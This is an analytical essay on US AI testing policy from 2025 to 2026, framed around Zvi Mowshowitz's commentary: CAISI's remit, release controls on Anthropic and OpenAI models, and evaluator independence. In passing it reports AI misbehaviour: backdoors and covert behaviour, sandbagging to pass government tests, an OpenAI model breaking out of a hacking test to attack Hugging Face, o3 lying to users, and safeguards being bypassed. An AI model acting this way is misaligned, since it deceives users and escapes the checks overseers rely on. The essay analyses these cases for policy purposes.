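His main complaint was that Lutnick's list included a search for backdoors and other covert behaviour in the AI systems of America's adversaries, but not in American systems. Backdoors are hidden features that let somebody control or misuse a system. Mowshowitz welcomed the search, but wrote that if OpenAI put a backdoor in a model, the government would need to know. He wanted CAISI to test American models after release as a bare minimum, on top of any voluntary testing beforehand. He acknowledged that Lutnick might fully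 agree and be choosing his words for how they sounded, "in which case, sure, carry on".

Mowshowitz was a little unfair to the announcement. Its introduction mentions finding vulnerabilities in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", and one of the duties it lists is to assess the capabilities of both American and foreign AI. But the duty to look for covert behaviour covers only adversaries' systems. That matters for loss of control, because covert behaviour is dangerous wherever a model's developer is based.

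Mowshowitz did not discuss a related difficulty with the phrase "demonstrable risks". Testers can demonstrate that a model gives useful advice on making a weapon, but it is much harder to demonstrate that a model able to recognise a test would escape human control. The words "such as" leave CAISI free to study loss of control, but a cautious official could read the sentence as a reason not to. Lutnick's examples also left out the ability to improve machine-learning programs, which the institute had tested in 2024 and which matters if AI systems begin to build their successors.

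Observers disagreed depending on whether they gave more weight to Lutnick's language or to his list. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from reducing long-term risk towards speed and competition. They noted that OpenAI had asked in March for the institute to become a single "front door" to government, and Lutnick did make it industry's main point of contact. They analysed 10,068 public comments on the administration's AI plans and found that nearly 94 percent of civil society groups prioritised safety, responsibility and the public interest. This is evidence that the administration was ignoring those groups, but not that the testers' work had changed.

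FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's primary role as "more or less the same". Carson, who had fought the February cuts, went further in a statement that MacKenzie published in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcoming the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". As an advocate for the institute, he had reason to praise officials for keeping it, but the list of duties supports him on most points, with loss of control the main exception.

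In July the White House published an AI Action Plan that asked CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, including how closely they followed the Chinese Communist Party's views. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Mowshowitz called this great but again wished CAISI would examine models in general, and for more than their politics. The plan also called for a research programme on how AI systems work inside and how to control them, close to the work he had feared would disappear along with the word "safety". He wrote that he was pleasantly surprised to see it there and that he would say no more.

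## From voluntary testing to government control of releases, 2026

American policy changed in spring 2026 because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so they could fix their systems before attackers had a comparable model. When the company wanted to admit more organisations, the White House refused, and Anthropic complied. In May, Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* described an administration "dragged, kicking and screaming" into supervising releases, while the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies fought over who should be in charge.

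The US institute was badly placed to win that fight. In April the White House had removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Between the two departures, Google, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the institute, joining OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commerce Department removed its description of the new agreements from its website in the same month, without explanation.

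President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a planned release to "other trusted partners". Public release could come later still. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order does not mention the institute, though the officials drawing up the framework must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST. It also states that nothing in the section on the framework authorises a mandatory licence.

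In June the administration also stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of models. At least one American result came out through UK AISI, which published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company concluded that it had to switch the models off for everyone. Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury Secretary. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #173* that officials then called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and that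 his attempt to explain why he saw no need for a shutdown "did not go well".

The public got Fable 5 back on 30 June. By then the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, and Sam Altman had told his staff that the government would approve access customer by customer.

### Permission before release

Mowshowitz had set out his position in May, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, after the New York Times reported that the White House was considering vetting models before release. Prior restraint means that a developer needs the government's permission to release a model. He thinks this is right, and will eventually be necessary, for the leading companies' largest models, if the procedures are formal and hard to abuse. He granted that it might still be too early, but argued that because AI abilities grow exponentially, a government that doesn't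 act too early will act too late.

He expected an informal version instead, and thought it would be worse in almost every way. If officials decide case by case without published rules, companies cannot plan, and those with good connections do better than outsiders. Officials also gain something they can trade for favours, which invites corruption. The Glasswing refusal had already shown the difficulty. The European Union had been pressing Anthropic to give important European firms access. Because officials did not have to give a reason for refusing, outsiders could not check their motives, and Mowshowitz could not tell whether the White House had acted for security reasons, to punish the Europeans, or to keep their systems open to American hacking.

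The GPT-5.6 decision was even closer to what Mowshowitz had feared. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, he called the policy "maximally terrible", though he took some comfort that treating OpenAI this way suggested the government was not simply trying to cripple Anthropic.

He blames the people who had refused to prepare. For years, he wrote, opponents of regulation such as the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks had insisted that no meaningful rules or transparency were needed. When the new hacking abilities frightened other officials, they had no procedure to follow and acted on misunderstandings. As he had predicted to 80,000 Hours in 2024, they used a blunt tool they already had, in this case export control. It fitted poorly because, Rasser notes, lawyers have not settled whether export rules cover a foreigner who uses a model on an American server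 when the software never leaves the country.

The events of June fit this explanation well, except that the government was not completely unprepared. Transformer reports that Fall's office seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and that the evaluation had little influence on what happened. Presidential advisers and cabinet members made the decision, and no law obliged them to listen to the testers. So the kind of state capacity Mowshowitz had wanted since 2023 did exist on a small scale, but the White House mostly ignored it. A larger institute might have been harder to ignore, but only a legal duty to consult it would have changed the procedure. Even with a good testing statute, a president who disliked a particular company could still have used export controls against it.

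### The institute as the channel

Mowshowitz thought that if the government was going to restrict releases, the US institute was the obvious body to do it through, because it had agreements with five leading developers and staff who knew how to test models. So far its tests had carried no consequences, although he pointed out that the government could always use what it learned to stop a release. He wanted to know whether a company could now fail a test. Even if none could, he would be glad to see the institute test every important model, because testing had not slowed releases much and officials would at least have a way to respond if something truly alarming turned up.

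The order issued the following month gave the main decision to the NSA. The choice was defensible, since the NSA knows far more about hacking than NIST does. But the order's threshold covers only hacking, while the institute's remit was broader. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not meet the threshold.

His claim about speed also rests on tests that could not block a release. A company has much more reason to dispute a result that decides whether it can sell its product than one that only provides information. In his post on GPT-5.6, Mowshowitz tried to estimate how much real delays would set developers back. He put the American lead over Chinese models at roughly nine months, so a two-month wait would leave seven, which he thought was enough. The first few weeks of waiting delay a launch by almost nothing, because a company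 has other work to finish first anyway. The delays also don't add up from one model to the next, because developers keep training the next model on the same schedule while the last one awaits release.

That last point counts against release controls as a way of making AI safer. Mowshowitz argued on The Cognitive Revolution in August that delaying public releases may not slow frontier development at all, and may widen the gap between what companies use internally and what everyone else can see. He would rather limit training runs and the computing power that companies can use on unreleased models, because he most fears models that help to build their successors. In November, he wrote in *AI #195* (Zvi, 2026) that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, or might not, and noted that Paul Christiano had gone on a podcast to warn about it.

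The New York Times had reported that Britain already had a system of government review like the one the White House was considering. Mowshowitz corrected this. The UK institute examines models before release, but companies take part voluntarily because they find the results useful. In the argument that followed, a commentator from the Abundance Institute, which opposes such rules, attacked "a UK-style pre-approval process" that Britain does not have. If anything, the British example supports the milder arrangement Mowshowitz said he would welcome, with regular tests and no veto. According to Transformer, the published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's two suspended models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. The British institute had almost six times the American institute's funding and more than three times its staff.

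### Chilson, and the argument over blame

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, had warned about the Glasswing refusal before Mowshowitz wrote his post. He thought that this veto did little harm but set a worrying precedent, and that arbitrary, informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour insiders. Mowshowitz agreed with all of that. But Chilson thought the White House was very unlikely to start vetting models, which he considered a bad idea, while Mowshowitz thought it was mostly a matter of time before it did.

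Within two months officials were deciding which customers could use GPT-5.6, so Mowshowitz had the better forecast. Chilson could still reply that the president had expressly declined to create a licensing system.

They also disagree about the remedy, and Chilson's position is stronger on this point. Mowshowitz accepts that the old objections apply to a formal system too. It slows the spread of useful technology, gives approved companies an advantage, and gives foreigners a reason not to depend on American AI. He claims only that clear rules reduce the damage. If a government could be trusted to leave releases alone, Chilson's preference for no vetting would be better than both alternatives. The events of spring 2026 are fairly good evidence that it can't, because this administration took office promising to remove restrictions on AI and intervened anyway once a model frightened it.

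After the GPT-5.6 decision, several opponents of regulation told Mowshowitz that he had got what he wanted. He replied that people who warned in January 2020 that Covid lockdowns might become necessary, and asked for preparations, did not cause the badly run lockdowns of March. This comparison works against the claim that warnings caused the policy, but is weaker against the more careful claim that anyone asking for government power should expect to get the version that the actual government will build. Mowshowitz called that "always an excellent point", but thought something like this was going to happen around this time regardless.

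One critic, SE Gyges, asked why Mowshowitz had said three weeks earlier that people should be happy about the executive order. Mowshowitz conceded that the question was fair. He had originally warned that the order gave the president almost unlimited leverage, and that a company would regret saying no to a programme that was voluntary on paper, but he had preferred the order to doing nothing. He now wrote that "happy" was the wrong word, but he still saw the order as a step towards formal procedures, and he noted that the apparatus it called for did not exist yet. The timing supports his view, because the White House had blocked the expansion of Glasswing before there was any order.

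Critics also say that safety advocates never supplied standards an official could use. Mowshowitz can point to Biden's 2023 order and to SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in 2024. He says that people debated the bill's clauses with the worst government abuses in mind. Both the order and the bill used computing power to determine which models they covered. Neither set a test result at which a developer had to hold a model back, which is what officials needed in June 2026. An unnamed source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Mowshowitz expected the phrase to cause a lot of confusion, because a model that can reproduce one of Mythos's findings may still be unable to do what makes Mythos unusual.

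The charge is therefore partly right, but writing such standards was the institute's job as well as the advocates'. In 2026 the institute had about $15 million, a third of it from a loan.

### Hidden abilities and evaluators who need inviting back

A commenter on Mowshowitz's May post observed that AI companies now had a strong incentive to sandbag, which means making a model look weaker in a test than it is. When tests had no consequences, a high score did a company no harm and could even serve as advertising. Once a high score delays a release, the company benefits from submitting an unfinished version or training the model to do badly on the kind of question it expects. Testers can partly guard against this by writing their own prompts, supplying their own tools and keeping the questions secret, as the NSA presumably does with its classified benchmark. But the framework in the June order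 relies on the developer to ask whether its model qualifies.

Private evaluators have a related problem. In summer 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, said in an episode recorded on 4 August that leaders of such groups had often told him their main concern was staying on good terms with the companies so that they would be invited back. He asked whether people in that position could say what they found.

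Mowshowitz called it a worry but was more optimistic than Labenz. He thought METR had become prominent enough that excluding it for a harsh report would cause a company more trouble than the report itself. He also believed that the companies want to know about their safety problems. His main argument was a comparison with bond ratings. If an agency rates a bond AAA when it deserves a single A, the bond still pays about 97 percent of the time, and nobody finds out. A false report about a model is exposed sooner. He gave the example of OpenAI's o3, which users quickly noticed was lying to them. If an evaluator had declared it honest, the company would have fooled "the 20 people like me who read the model card" for about a day, and made them angry.

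This is convincing for faults that ordinary users run into, but much less so for rare and dangerous abilities, as Mowshowitz's own remarks later in the interview suggest. He said that hacking gives early warnings, because criminals attack easy targets first, whereas in biology there is very little between nothing happening and something terrible. He guessed that there was a 5 percent chance of a really serious biological incident in the next twelve months. If an evaluator misses or plays down a model's ability to help cause such an incident, or a company hides that ability to get past a government test, millions of satisfied users will not expose it, and the first person to do so may be a terrorist.

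Honesty is also of limited use without enough access. In April the British institute could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. In August Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could guarantee continued access for evaluators without heavy government rules.

The companies have since volunteered for more outside evaluation. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was happy that OpenAI was doing this at all, voluntarily and with credible partners. He also wrote that the arrangement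 fell short of Altman's promise, and that OpenAI appeared to be retreating from it.

### The institute moves closer to the White House

The administration completed its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it. That month, Mowshowitz told The Cognitive Revolution that nobody seriously pretended the guidelines were voluntary. He said Anthropic had declined to take Fable down when the White House first called, but had ended up taking it down until it could persuade officials to let it return.

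In September the administration asked companies to let American testers examine new models before the UK institute did. If that leaves the UK institute less time before a release, it will have less chance to find flaws, even though it has more staff and a better record of finding them than the American testers.

By October the US institute had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press story in which two unnamed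 former officials said the arrangement was informal. The institute still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was filling in. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the institute's reports had stopped.

Some people thought that being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and perhaps more money, and after June it clearly needed both. Critics feared that officials would soften or bury its findings to suit the industry. Mowshowitz's reasons for trusting METR do little to ease that fear. METR can be harsh because it can make its complaints public, and a company that shut it out would have to explain why. A CAISSI tester who finds something alarming now reports to superiors who may already have promised the company its release date, and the public will not see the report.
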